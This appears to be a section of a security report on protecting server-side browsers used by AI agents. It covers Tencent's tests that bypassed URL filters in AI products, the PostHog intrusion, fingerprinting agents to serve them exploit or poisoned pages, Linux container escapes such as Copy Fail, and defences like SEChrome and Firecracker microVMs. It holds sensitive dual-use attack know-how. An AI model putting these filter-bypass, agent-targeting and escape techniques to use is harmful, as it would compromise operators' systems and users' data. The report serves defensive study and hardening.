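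### Tencent's tests of AI products

In a white paper published in February 2026, Li and Wang report testing several products with server-side browsers and finding that attackers could run code outside the browser sandbox in more than one of them. The affected products have over a billion users combined, and some come from leading technology companies, which Li and Wang do not name. They also do not say how many products withstood the tests, so their results show that the problem exists at large companies but not how common it is.

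They divide an attack into five stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker looks for any feature that makes the company's server open a web address. Web search is an obvious one, but link previews, PDF generation and images in chat replies may do it too. In evasion, the attacker gets past any filter on addresses or scripts. In fingerprinting, the attacker's page loads and tests which functions, style properties and JavaScript syntax the browser supports. This reveals the browser's true version, since the version a browser reports is easy to fake. In exploitation, the attacker picks an exploit for that version and runs it. Post-exploitation covers everything afterwards, such as escaping the browser sandbox if there is one, reading credentials and probing the internal network.

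Li and Wang describe four cases, and in three of them the testers had to get past a filter. One AI search product let its browser open only sites on an approved list. Some large search sites on the list use forwarding links, which redirect visitors to another address. The testers submitted a forwarding link that led to their own server. The product checked the first address, found it on the list, and let the browser follow the link.

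A second product had three features that were harmless on their own. It could analyse a web page, publish the result as a public link on its own domain, and take screenshots of approved addresses. The testers had it analyse a page with malicious code, and the code ended up in the result. They published the result and asked for a screenshot of it. The screenshot service accepted addresses on the company's own domain, so it opened the page and ran the code.

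A third product removed script tags, the usual containers for JavaScript, from the pages it opened. But it left in place any code that a page had attached to an event, such as an image failing to load. In the fourth case, the indexing crawler visited the testers' server three days after the product's chat interface had refused to open it. The crawler apparently did not apply the chat interface's filter, so the testers did not have to bypass it.

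The products differed less in what the testers found behind the filter.

| Case | Browser | Browser sandbox | How far the testers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding link | Chrome 120 | Off | Control of the server |
| Shared page and screenshot | An older version, number not given | On | Code execution in the renderer, then access to the cloud metadata service |
| Script attached to an event | Chrome 121 | Not stated, but probably off | Control of the server |
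| Hidden crawler | Chrome 122 | Off | Control of the server |

The testers used a published vulnerability in every case, plus further flaws where they needed to escape the V8 sandbox. In the third case, a memory protection in Chrome made them use one extra flaw. They mention no escape from the browser sandbox in that case, so it was probably off. Li and Wang also don't describe breaking out of a container in any of these cases, so if the browser ran in one, "control of the server" may mean control of only that container.

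The screenshot case best shows why turning the sandbox back on may not be enough. The testers ran code in the renderer and tried to read a file about their own process. When that failed, they concluded that the browser sandbox was active. They then used server-side request forgery, which makes a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses, to reach the cloud metadata service. Li and Wang do not explain how they sent the request or whether they took any credentials, but sending it did not require escaping the sandbox. A sandboxed renderer has no network access of its own, but it can load resources through the browser, as every web page does, and this browser could reach internal addresses. Only network rules outside the browser reliably block such requests, and a virtual machine would need the same rules.

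Stricter address filters would have helped in some cases. The forwarding link would have failed if the search product had checked every address its browser went on to, rather than only the first. Playwright's server for language models has the same gap. Its developers warn that its lists of allowed and blocked sites do not affect redirects and are "not a security boundary". But a list of trusted domains would not have stopped the screenshot attack, because the malicious page was on the company's own domain.

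That company also had an up-to-date browser in its page-reading feature and an old one in its screenshot service. A team can update the browser it knows best and wrongly believe that it has updated them all. To avoid missing any, it has to find every program that opens web pages, including services that no customer sees.

### The PostHog intrusion

Li and Wang describe their cases only from the attacker's side, but both sides published accounts of an intrusion at PostHog, which makes web analytics software. PostHog used the browser to take screenshots for heatmaps, pictures of a web page that show where visitors click, and not to run an AI agent. Still, the setup closely resembles the one Li and Wang describe. A server opened web pages in an old Chromium, driven by Playwright, in a container that also held valuable secrets.

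*Breaking into PostHog*, by Hacktron's chief research officer, Jaiswal, describes the attack. He first looked for a way to tamper with PostHog's published software packages, because Hacktron uses PostHog. He found nothing and turned to the product's code, where an automated scan flagged that PostHog launched Chromium with `--no-sandbox` for heatmaps. He writes that most security teams would simply report this, but he wanted to show what it could lead to.

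The browser was Chrome 139, which had a known V8 vulnerability, CVE-2026-7899. Jaiswal directed Claude to write the exploit. He needed a second flaw to escape the V8 sandbox, but he didn't need one for the browser sandbox because it was turned off. After about 36 hours, he had a command line inside one of PostHog's production containers. The container's environment variables held database credentials, encryption keys and API secrets in plain text.

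PostHog found out by accident, after Jaiswal included some of the secrets as evidence in an unlisted GitHub note about his findings. GitHub, which scans for leaked credentials, notified the companies that had issued them, including AWS. According to PostHog's *Security advisories*, the alert arrived at 23:55 UTC on Friday, May 29, 2026. PostHog declared an incident 13 minutes later, contacted Jaiswal at 00:16, and began replacing its credentials at 00:24. Jaiswal had confirmed how he got in by 01:37, and PostHog deployed an updated Playwright and Chromium at 02:40.

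The response was quick, but it began with a mistake by Jaiswal that a criminal would be unlikely to make. PostHog does not mention any alert from the exploit, the new command line in a production container or the reading of the secrets. If Jaiswal had kept the credentials on his own computer, the company might not have known about the intrusion until he sent his report.

The two accounts differ on how serious the incident was. Jaiswal writes that he had access to the production database. PostHog rates the incident as critical but states that nobody viewed or changed customer data, and that only its US service was affected. Both accounts can be true if Jaiswal held the database credentials and did not use them. PostHog bases its conclusion on AWS activity logs, the cloud security tool Wiz, and the researchers' own confirmation. That confirmation is credible because it came from a security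 company preparing a report, but PostHog could not have relied on the same assurance from a malicious attacker.

PostHog already knew that the sandbox was off. It calls this a legacy configuration that it had planned to change, and concludes that a sandbox would have kept the exploit inside the browser process. That is right for Jaiswal's exploit, because he had no way out of the browser sandbox. However, Li and Wang's screenshot case shows that an attacker confined to the renderer can still do damage if the browser can reach internal services.

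A virtual machine, though, might not have helped, because the credentials were already in the container and Jaiswal never needed to leave it. If PostHog had put the same container in a virtual machine, with the same environment variables, he would have found the same secrets. The browser would have needed its own machine with no secrets inside. PostHog is now doing something like this by moving its uses of Chromium out of its own containers to an external service.

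PostHog is also considering removing the command shell from these containers, and it wants to rely less on long-lived secrets, which an attacker can keep using until someone replaces them. Where it can, it already uses credentials that expire and renew automatically, but many outside services still offer only permanent keys. Replacing those keys was slow, manual work, partly because the company lacked good records of where each one came from and who could change it.

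### How a page recognises an agent's browser

An attacker who wants to reach agents can set up a web server to examine each visitor and send a malicious page only to browsers the exploit is likely to work on. Other visitors get an ordinary page.

A web server can start to fingerprint a browser before sending it the page. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it first sends an unencrypted list of the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of this list are typical of particular software. The server also sees the visitor's network address, which may belong to a cloud company rather than a home internet provider. Once the page loads, a script can add details such as the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores to the fingerprint.

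Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how much such evidence reveals. Between January and May 2026, they had six AI agents visit test sites with defences against bots, including CAPTCHAs and free tools from the web security company Cloudflare. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still tell all six from human visitors and from one another by combining evidence from the network connection, the request and the browser. They did this from single requests, without tracking the visitor's behaviour over time, which matters because an attacker with an exploit has to decide what to send as soon as the browser arrives.

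*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared browser fingerprints with behaviour as ways to identify visitors. Seven agents booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website, with 1,000 trials for each agent, and 56 students did the same tasks. A program trained to identify the visitor scored 0.82 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure when it used only the browser's fingerprint, and more than 0.999 when it used typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents.

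A page can identify an agent more accurately from its behaviour than from its browser fingerprint, but it has to wait for the agent to act. An attacker who wants to attack as soon as the agent arrives has to rely on the fingerprint, and the lower score for fingerprints understates the danger. Most of the errors came from confusing three agents that ran on the researchers' own computers and shared fingerprints with each other, and an attacker with a Chromium exploit may not care which of the three it is. None of the agents shared a fingerprint with a student, although Wang and colleagues caution that overlaps could well occur outside their small sample.

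The agents that ran in the cloud had especially uniform fingerprints. In its 1,000 trials, Manus produced only five different fingerprints and ChatGPT Agent seven, while the 56 students produced 57. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. It sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac, but still pasted text with Ctrl+V, which is not the Mac shortcut. This uniformity is probably a side effect of good isolation. If an operator starts every session from the same clean image, the browsers will look alike, and an attacker who has studied one session can recognise the others.

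Fayolle and colleagues found that agents' attempts to avoid detection often made them easier to detect. Skyvern, one of the agents in the other study, shows how this can happen. It reported the same screen size, a New York time zone and no browser plugins whether it ran on a Mac or on Linux. These substituted values helped to distinguish it from the other agents, most of which reported the real details of the computer they were on.

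These two studies measured recognition of agents but did not examine how a hostile site might use it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that some sites already respond to suspected bots with CAPTCHAs or deliberately misleading content. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes an attack in which a site shows agents a poisoned page that human visitors never see. The attack is meant to mislead the model, but a site could deliver a browser exploit in the same way.

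Selective delivery also makes such an attack harder to investigate. If an operator opens a suspicious page on a laptop, the page may look harmless. A security scanner may also miss the exploit unless the scanner closely resembles the target. An exploit that few people receive is less likely to reach someone who reports it, which is particularly useful to an attacker with an expensive zero-day.

### Whether criminals have used zero-days on agents

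Researchers carried out all of these intrusions using n-days. Li and Wang expect attackers to use zero-days on server-side browsers, because these are closer to a company's valuable systems than an employee's laptop is, but they give no example of such an attack. PostHog found no sign that anyone other than the researchers had used its flaw.

Attacks on browsers that run on servers may go undetected. Headless Chrome shares its code with the desktop version, so an attacker with one of the eight Chrome zero-days exploited in 2026 could probably have used it on a server too. PostHog learned of its intrusion only because the intruder posted the stolen secrets where an automated scanner could find them. An attacker who served the exploit only to agents and handled the stolen data carefully would leave much less evidence.

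Another, simpler explanation for the lack of known cases is that attackers have little reason to use a zero-day on a browser they can compromise through a published flaw. If Li and Wang's products are typical, many server-side browsers have been vulnerable to published flaws. Some would-be attackers still lack the skill to turn such a flaw into a working exploit. When Jaiswal later gave the flaws from the PostHog attack to three models that anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards, none completed the exploit, though two escaped the V8 sandbox. He estimates that such models are about four months behind the leading ones at this kind of work.

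## From a container to the host it runs on

Jaiswal did not have to leave PostHog's container because the secrets he wanted were already in it. An attacker who wants other customers' sessions or the host server itself has to escape the container. The usual target is the Linux kernel, because all containers on a host share it. In 2026, researchers, some of them using AI tools, published a series of kernel flaws that let an ordinary program take over the machine. At least three could be exploited from inside a container.

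### What a container restricts

Docker and similar programs build a container from several Linux kernel features, each of which restricts something different.

Namespaces, which Chrome's sandbox also uses, limit which files, processes and network connections a process can see. A user namespace gives a process its own set of user IDs, so it can be root inside the namespace and an ordinary user outside.

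Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a group of processes can use. Li and Wang recommend these limits for server-side browsers, because a malicious page could otherwise run an endless loop or fill the memory until other sessions stop working. The limits don't stop an exploit that needs few resources.

Capabilities divide root's power into separate permissions. A process with CAP_NET_ADMIN can reconfigure the network, and one with CAP_NET_RAW can send packets it has built itself. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that it comes close to full root. Docker gives a container only a short list of capabilities by default, so root in a container is much weaker than root on the host.

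Seccomp filters a container's system calls, as it does a renderer's. A filter can also check simple values passed with a call, such as the type of network socket requested, but it cannot follow a pointer to values elsewhere in memory. Many hosts add AppArmor or SELinux, which check a program's actions deeper inside the kernel, when the kernel is about to open a file or create a socket.

Even with these restrictions, containers share the host's kernel. When programs in two containers open files, each program looks in its own file tree, but the same kernel code reads the files and keeps them in the same memory. This sharing is a large part of why containers start quickly and use few resources. It also means that a bug in any kernel code that one container can reach may endanger all the others. The kernel records each process's namespaces and capabilities, so an attacker who controls the kernel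 can change those records.

### Copy Fail

The security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) on April 29, 2026. It affects nearly every Linux distribution with a kernel built between 2017 and the fix.

When a program reads a file, Linux keeps the contents in an area of memory called the page cache, so later reads don't have to wait for the disk. Copy Fail lets a user with read-only access to a file change this cached copy, four bytes at a time. The user chooses the file, the position and the new bytes, and can repeat the write to make a longer change. The file on disk does not change, but programs that read the file get the altered copy, and if the file is itself a program, the kernel runs the altered copy.

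Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, traces the flaw to changes that developers made over six years. In 2011 they added code for a type of encryption used in secure network connections. The code used part of its caller's memory as scratch space, which was harmless because only the kernel called it. In 2015 an update made it write four bytes just past the end of its proper output. The same year, Linux began to let ordinary programs pass a file's contents to its encryption code by reference, without copying them. The file's pages were still in a separate input area, out of reach of the stray write. In 2017 an optimisation put input and output in the same area, so the four bytes landed in the file's cached pages. Each change was reasonable by itself, and nobody connected them for nearly a decade.

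Most kernel exploits corrupt the kernel's own memory. They often depend on exact timing or a particular kernel version, and a failed attempt can crash the machine. Copy Fail doesn't depend on timing or guesswork. Theori used the same 732-byte script to become root on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE by altering the cached copy of a standard program that runs with root's privileges.

Theori's AI scanning tool, Xint Code, found Copy Fail in about an hour with human guidance. Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher, had studied how programs can reach the kernel's encryption code and suspected that cached file pages might end up somewhere they should not. His colleagues gave the tool a prompt of a few sentences that named the encryption code and included Lee's observation. Copy Fail was the most serious flaw the scan found, and another also gives root. That hour doesn't include Lee's earlier research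 or the work of writing an exploit, but a specialist would have taken far longer to check every path through that code by hand.

Theori reported the flaw on March 23, and the fix entered the main Linux source code on April 1. Servers get their kernels through distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat, which must package the fix first. According to InfoQ (2026), major distributions started shipping it only in the days after the public disclosure. For four weeks, anyone who understood the published change could have worked out the flaw while most servers were still vulnerable. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a notice from the day after the disclosure, mentions reports of real attacks.

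### How one container changes another's files

A container's files come from an image, which is a stack of read-only layers. A typical image has separate layers for a basic Linux system, a programming language and the application. The container gets one private layer on top for its own changes. To save space, the host stores identical layers only once, even if they belong to images with different names. Im's follow-up, also titled *Copy Fail* (2026), gives the example of a Python image, a web application built on it and a Redis database, which all use the same Debian layer.

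If a program in a container tries to change a file in a shared layer, Linux first makes a private copy for that container. Copy Fail avoids the ordinary way of writing to a file, so Linux never makes the copy, and the change goes into the cached original that all the containers read.

In Im's demonstration, the attacker controlled a container based on the Python image. A payments service ran on the same server in a container with stricter security settings. It used its own image, which was built on the Python one. The attacker altered a cached Python file, and the next time the payments service loaded that file, it ran the attacker's code.

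Browser agents are particularly vulnerable to this attack because an operator usually starts every session from the same image, so all sessions on a host share all of their layers, including the browser itself. Destroying the container when the session ends would not undo the damage, because the altered page stays in the host's memory until the kernel reclaims the space or the operator removes the layer. Sessions that start in the meantime may load it. Scanners that check images or disks do not detect the change, but Im thinks a tool that checks the memory of running programs could in principle.

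The attacker can reach the host in a similar way. One route is through containers that can access some of the host's folders, as many monitoring and logging tools need to. The other is through runc, the program that starts containers on most Docker and Kubernetes systems. After a 2019 flaw let containers overwrite runc, its developers protected it by making a temporary copy for each container start. They later replaced the copies with a read-only view of the host's runc file, which saved memory because all containers could share one cached version. This was safe as long as read-only access prevented changes to the file. With Copy Fail, an attacker can alter the cached runc, and the host then runs the altered version as root. Im used this to get a command line on an AWS server from an unprivileged container.

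An attacker would have needed a browser exploit before a web page could use Copy Fail. Chrome's sandbox, when enabled, keeps a compromised renderer away from almost all vulnerable kernel code. On a server running Chrome with `--no-sandbox`, an unpatched kernel and Docker's defaults of the time, a renderer exploit and Copy Fail would have been enough to get from a page to the host. Xint's *Copy Fail*, a summary for administrators, lists "agent sandboxes" among the systems to patch first.

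### Flaws in runc and in the configuration

Some escapes exploit the container runtime instead of the kernel. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc announced three serious flaws in it. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that Linux exposes many kernel settings as files in a folder called `/proc`, and that some of these settings can make the host run a program with full privileges. When runc starts a container, it covers the dangerous files or makes them read-only. An attacker who swapped certain files at the right moment could make runc leave a dangerous file writable or write to the wrong one.

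All three attacks depend on starting a container with an unusual arrangement of mounted files, which typically comes from an image the attacker prepared. They are therefore a serious threat to a service that runs its customers' images, but much less useful to the author of a malicious web page, who takes over a browser in a container that the operator built and has already started. They were also easier to fix than Copy Fail, because an operator could update runc without changing the kernel.

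A more recent Docker flaw, fixed on November 24, 2026, in version 29.10.1, is closer to the browser agent's situation. While someone was copying files into a running container with `docker cp`, a process in the container could make a read-only folder mounted from the host writable, and the copied files could then change that folder on the host. An operator who uses this command to move users' uploads into browser sessions, and also mounts a host folder in the container, would have met the necessary conditions.

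An attacker can reach the host through documented features, without exploiting any flaw, if the operator has started the container in Docker's privileged mode or given it the socket that controls Docker. These mistakes can be as damaging as a kernel flaw, but the operator can find them by reading the configuration, and they stay fixed, whereas nobody can check a kernel for undiscovered flaws.

### More kernel flaws in 2026

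A week after Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, which InfoQ describes as a pair of flaws of the same class. They were in different parts of the kernel, so operators who had just disabled the faulty encryption module still had to deal with them. By early July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* had nine entries for 2026, all with public exploit code. It marks two, Copy Fail and a flaw called Bad Epoll, as exploited by attackers. Not all nine allow an attacker to escape a container.

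GhostLock lets an attacker escape a container and gain root. The flaw dates from 2011 and is in the code behind futexes, which programs use to make one thread wait for another. According to Cozystack's *CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock)* (2026), an attacker needs no capabilities and no user namespaces. Krčmář reports in *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota* that the finders say their exploit works 97% of the time, and Google paid them $92,337 through its reward programme for kernel exploits. The timing was better for defenders than with Copy Fail. Linux developers released a patch in April, according to SecurityWeek's *15-Year-Old Linux Vulnerability ‘GhostLock’ Earns Researchers $92k From Google*, and the exploit code came out in July, so operators who updated regularly were probably safe by then.

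An AI system did much more of the work on SCTPhantom, a flaw in the kernel's support for a little-used network protocol called SCTP. Tencent's *SCTPhantom* (2026) reports that Corvus AI, a system of several cooperating agents, identified the flaw on July 12. Fifteen days later the team had a working container escape. The test container had the default seccomp profile and neither CAP_NET_ADMIN nor CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and six of eight attempts gave root on the host. The other two failed without crashing the kernel, so an attacker could have tried again. Early versions of the exploit appeared to need CAP_NET_ADMIN, so an operator could have wrongly concluded that containers without it were safe, but Corvus AI later found a way to remove that requirement.

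In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that six more flaws had become public together, one with a working root exploit and no fix in the kernel's source code. In late November, Fadilpašić (2026) covered NFS2ROOT, a 12-year-old memory bug, in *Linux users beware*.

The most worrying kernel flaws for a browser operator are the few that an attacker can use from inside a sandboxed renderer, because they let the attacker skip both the rest of the browser and the container. Google Project Zero (2025), the company's vulnerability research team, went directly from code execution in Chrome's renderer to the kernel through a flaw in a rare option for sending messages between processes. Chrome did not use the option, but its sandbox allowed it in renderers until Google blocked it. Attackers can also trigger Bad Epoll from the renderer,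 but Google cannot block epoll in the same way. Epoll lets a program wait for activity on many files or connections at once, and Engelhardt (2026), in *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android*, quotes a warning that browsers and network services rely on it and that nobody can switch it off.

### The best case for containers

An operator can make a container much harder to escape than Docker's defaults did in April 2026. The most useful measure is to patch the kernel quickly. This takes more work than updating a browser because it usually means moving sessions off each server and restarting it. It also depends on the distribution releasing a fix. Docker's *Mitigating CVE-2026-31431 (“Copy Fail”) in Docker Engine*, dated four weeks after the disclosure, still lists Ubuntu as having no kernel fix.

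In the meantime, the operator can block the kernel feature that an exploit needs. Copy Fail depends on AF_ALG, a socket type that lets programs use the kernel's encryption code. Few programs need it, and Im lists a seccomp rule that blocks it as a complete defence. But *Local Stops Meaning Local When the Kernel Has Roommates* (2026) cites tests in which containers could open AF_ALG sockets with the default seccomp profile on, even under "Restricted", the strictest of Kubernetes' standard security levels.

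Docker took two tries to block AF_ALG for everyone. Docker (2026) first changed its seccomp profile, but programs can also create sockets through an older system call that passes the socket type by pointer, where seccomp cannot read it. Docker therefore blocked the older call entirely, and many 32-bit programs lost their network connection. The next release allowed the call again and added rules to AppArmor and SELinux, which can refuse the socket when the kernel creates it. On a host that runs neither, programs can still use the older call to get around Docker's block.

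Cormack had withdrawn an earlier Docker ban on rarely used socket types because of the same system call, in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*. Docker blocked obsolete socket types by default on November 16, 2026, this time in both its seccomp and AppArmor profiles. Operators can set stricter rules without waiting for such defaults. A browser needs only a few socket types, and blocking the rest also protects against undiscovered flaws. SCTPhantom, for example, needed SCTP, raw and packet sockets, so a container without them would probably have been safe from it.

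Running the browser without root is good practice, but it would not have stopped Copy Fail or GhostLock, because any user can exploit them. It helps against two of the three runc flaws, because an ordinary user cannot write to the dangerous settings files. Li and Wang also recommend a read-only file system with a small temporary area that is erased when the container restarts. This keeps an attacker from leaving scheduled tasks or login keys behind. A read-only file system does not stop Copy Fail, because the attacker only needs permission to read.

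With all of these measures in place and the browser sandbox on, an attacker with a malicious page usually needs a renderer exploit, a browser sandbox escape and an unpatched kernel flaw that the container's rules leave within reach to get to the host. None of the intrusions that Li and Wang or Jaiswal describe broke through comparable defenses. A hardened container may well be enough for a company that runs only its own sessions and applies kernel updates to its servers within days.

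The case is weaker when strangers share the host. Chrome cannot run without futexes or epoll, so no profile can block them. In a mailing-list discussion of GhostLock, one participant wrote that this left "no good mitigation". Vega Agent (2026), in *Linux*, replied for the finders that a kernel setting which randomises the position of certain data would cut the exploit's best possible success rate to less than 2%, and called that good enough for a personal computer or server. The remaining risk is greater on a host that opens thousands of untrusted pages a day, because an attacker may get many attempts. Any kernel escape also exposes every tenant on the machine, so each customer depends on the operator to fix flaws soon after they are discovered.

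### SEChrome

Li and Wang's own solution is SEChrome, an open-source wrapper that restricts what the browser can do after an attacker has taken it over. It monitors the browser's system calls and blocks any action involving files, programs or network requests that isn't on its lists of permitted actions. A browser that takes screenshots doesn't need to start a command shell or read a password file, so SEChrome can block both without knowing which flaw the attacker used.

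It does this with either seccomp, which works inside the kernel, or ptrace, a Linux debugging feature that pauses the browser at each call so that a separate program can inspect it. Ptrace allows more detailed checks and better logs, but switching between the browser and the inspecting program takes time. Li and Wang measured how much each version slowed Chrome 143 on three standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Slowdown with seccomp | Slowdown with ptrace |
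|---|---|---|
| Speedometer (general web performance) | 0.69% | 33.10% |
| MotionMark (graphics) | 0.05% | 23.72% |
| JetStream (JavaScript and WebAssembly) | 1.82% | 11.31% |

The seccomp version barely slows the browser, but according to Li and Wang it requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which some managed services, such as AWS Fargate, may not grant. An operator on a platform that withholds this capability has to use the ptrace version, which runs almost anywhere without special privileges. With ptrace, the browser loses a third of its speed, which is a serious drawback on pages with heavy scripts.

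SEChrome stopped all the attacks in Li and Wang's tests on older versions of Chrome. They list five of the vulnerabilities, all of them browser flaws. Starting Chrome with a V8 compiler switched off protected against one, because the faulty code never ran. For the other four, SEChrome blocked the attacker from starting programs or reading files that were not on its lists. Li and Wang do not report trying to attack the kernel from behind SEChrome. They acknowledge that a kernel vulnerability could break through it, so they also recommend separate network and container isolation. SEChrome cannot do much to protect the current session's data, because the browser has to handle that session's pages.

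They also suggest turning off browser features that a task does not need. By their count, about 16% of Chrome's high-severity flaws from 2023 to 2025 involved graphics features, and about 23% involved V8's compilers. Turning both off avoids nearly 40% of such flaws, but scripts run more slowly and some sites stop working properly. That may be fine for a tool that extracts text, but no one can know in advance which features a general-purpose browser agent will need.

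### When Chrome's sandbox and the container conflict

The operator's two main defences against a browser exploit, Chrome's sandbox and the Docker container, conflict. Chrome's sandbox needs either permission to create user namespaces or the broader CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability, and Docker grants neither by default.

A process that creates a user namespace becomes root inside it, with full capabilities over the namespace's own resources, such as a private network. It still cannot reconfigure the host's network, but it can now trigger kernel code that normally only administrators can use, and an attacker can try to exploit any bug in that code. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes one such bug, CVE-2025-38617, which had been in Linux since 2005. Exploiting it requires CAP_NET_RAW, which an ordinary user could get by creating a user namespace, and it led to full control of the machine and escape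 from the container. The Hacker News reports on a 2026 exploit, developed with AI help, that also requires user namespaces. Docker's default ban on creating user namespaces stops an attacker from getting extra privileges this way.

User namespaces can also make a container safer, so the advice on them can be confusing. Sarai recommends putting the whole container in a user namespace before it starts, so that its root account has no special rights on the host. The risk comes from letting programs inside the container create further user namespaces once it is running, which Chrome tries to do.

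For most browser agents, it is still better to give Chrome the permission. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed renderer cannot use the container's extra permissions without first reaching the main browser process, because the renderer's system call filter is much stricter than Docker's. With the sandbox off, the attacker can make every system call that Docker's profile allows, which in April 2026 included those needed for Copy Fail.

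Li and Wang accept either a modified seccomp profile or CAP_SYS_ADMIN as an alternative to `--no-sandbox`. A profile that adds only the namespace calls, and still blocks unnecessary socket types, grants the container much less privilege than CAP_SYS_ADMIN does.

On a shared host, Chrome's sandbox mainly protects the session that opened the malicious page, while the container's restrictions protect everyone else on the machine. If an operator relaxes those restrictions for the sake of Chrome's sandbox, that session becomes safer, but all tenants are slightly more exposed to an attacker who escapes the browser. Running each session in a virtual machine largely removes this conflict, because each session then has its own kernel and the extra kernel code that Chrome's sandbox exposes belongs to that session alone. Im lists virtual machines and the user-space kernel gVisor among the defences that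 work against Copy Fail, since neither shares the host's page cache with the attacker.

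## One virtual machine per session, compared with containers

If each session has its own virtual machine, an attacker who takes over the kernel underneath the browser is still inside that machine. To reach the host, they must exploit at least one more flaw, in a much smaller body of code.

### How the processor separates a guest from the host

On Linux, the virtual machine monitor (VMM) is an ordinary program. It sets aside memory for the guest and runs the guest through KVM, the part of the host's kernel that operates the processor's virtualisation features. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the open-source VMM that AWS wrote for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. Agent platforms such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox now use Firecracker too, according to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026).

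Once KVM starts the guest, the processor runs the guest's instructions directly, in guest mode. The guest's kernel schedules programs and handles system calls as any kernel does. When Chrome inside the guest makes a system call to open a file, the call goes to the guest's kernel, and the host's kernel never receives it.

The most important restriction in guest mode is on memory. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor converts to physical addresses using tables that the kernel keeps. In a virtual machine, the processor converts each address twice. The guest's own tables give a "physical" address that has meaning only inside the guest. Then, in a step called second-level address translation, a second set of tables, which KVM maintains, converts this to a real address in the host's memory. An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can change the first tables but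 not the second, which cover only the memory KVM has given this guest. The attacker therefore cannot construct an address that refers to the host's private memory or another session's. A container lacks this protection because the kernel it runs on can address all the memory in the machine.

Some actions cannot finish in guest mode. When the guest uses a virtual device, the processor stops the guest and hands control to KVM. This is called an exit. KVM handles some exits itself and passes others to the VMM. Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents, describes the VMM's part as a loop in which a thread calls KVM to run the guest until something needs attention, handles it, and calls KVM again. For example, to send data over the network, the guest's kernel puts packets in memory that the VMM can also read, then signals the virtual network card. The signal causes an exit, and the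 VMM passes the packets to a network interface on the host.

An attacker who controls the guest can put malformed requests in that shared memory, so every emulated device is a possible way out. QEMU, an older VMM, emulates more than 40 devices and had over 1.4 million lines of code when Agache and colleagues wrote. Firecracker then had about 50,000 lines, written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It emulated only a network card, a disk, a serial console and part of a keyboard controller. AWS chose a virtual disk over a shared folder because the folder would have exposed the host's complicated file-system code. Firecracker has since gained more devices. Browserbase describes vsock, a direct channel between guest and host, and Firecracker's README lists other optional devices. A browser session needs few of these, and the operator can leave out the rest to reduce the code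 an attacker can reach.

Before Firecracker starts, a companion program called the jailer gives it a directory that contains only what its one virtual machine needs, hides the host's other processes from it, removes its root privileges and limits its system calls. According to Browserbase, each kind of thread in Firecracker has its own list of permitted calls, so the threads that run guest code cannot open a network socket.

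The jailer confines the VMM with the same kernel features that containers use, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the VMM lands in something like a very strict container and usually needs another flaw to escape. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a notice about a flaw in the jailer, calls the jailer a "second line of defense". The jailer does not confine KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, so a flaw in KVM can lead straight to the host.

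A microVM's VMM still uses the host's kernel, so Prasakis's summary of the case for microVMs, that the host's kernel is "not reachable", is a little too strong. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran two workloads in five sandbox products and recorded which system calls reached the host. The light workload only echoed text, and the heavy one loaded Python's data-analysis libraries. Firecracker made 13 different calls in both, while a container made 57 in the light workload and 62 in the heavy one. Firecracker's count stayed the same because the heavy workload's extra system calls went to the guest's kernel. Chrome might produce other numbers, and the container product ran in Docker's privileged mode, but the difference between Firecracker and the container follows from their designs.

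### A session from start to deletion

The agent's harness and driver are safest outside the virtual machine, with only the browser and its supporting programs inside. When a user starts a task, the operator's software launches Firecracker through the jailer and specifies the kernel, disk and network interface. The guest then boots and starts Chrome.

Alternatively, the operator can restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the memory and device state of a machine that has already booted. Browserbase says the restored machine "wakes up in the middle of its life", so Chrome can already be open. The operator has to take the snapshot before any user's data enters the machine, or every session restored from it will contain that data.

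Snapshots also weaken address randomization, because all machines restored from one snapshot share the same randomly chosen memory addresses. An attacker who learned the layout in one session could probably reuse it in the next without needing a flaw that leaks an address. Starting Chrome after the restore gives the browser a new layout, provided the guest's random-number generator gets fresh input first, but the guest's kernel keeps the layout from the snapshot.

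During the task, the driver sends commands into the guest, and the guest sends back page snapshots, screenshots and downloaded files. This traffic can use the guest's network connection or vsock. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that runs every agent job in its own microVM, gives vsock as a reason for choosing Firecracker, because vsock lets the host offer the guest "exactly the channels it chooses".

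An attacker who controls the guest also controls all the data it sends to the host. In Lambda, a small program inside each microVM exchanges messages with a manager on the host. Agache and colleagues stress that this protocol matters for security because it is the boundary between one customer's machine and software that all customers share. The same is true of a browser service. If the program that reads the guest's replies has a flaw, a malformed reply may let the attacker into the operator's own systems even if the VMM has no flaw. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping that program simple and by never opening downloaded files on the host.

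When the task ends, the operator's software stops the Firecracker process and deletes the session's disk. This removes the cookies, downloads and open pages, along with any program the attacker left running. Deleting a container removes most of the same things. If an operator is only worried about leaving one user's cookies for the next user, a reliably deleted container works as well as a virtual machine.

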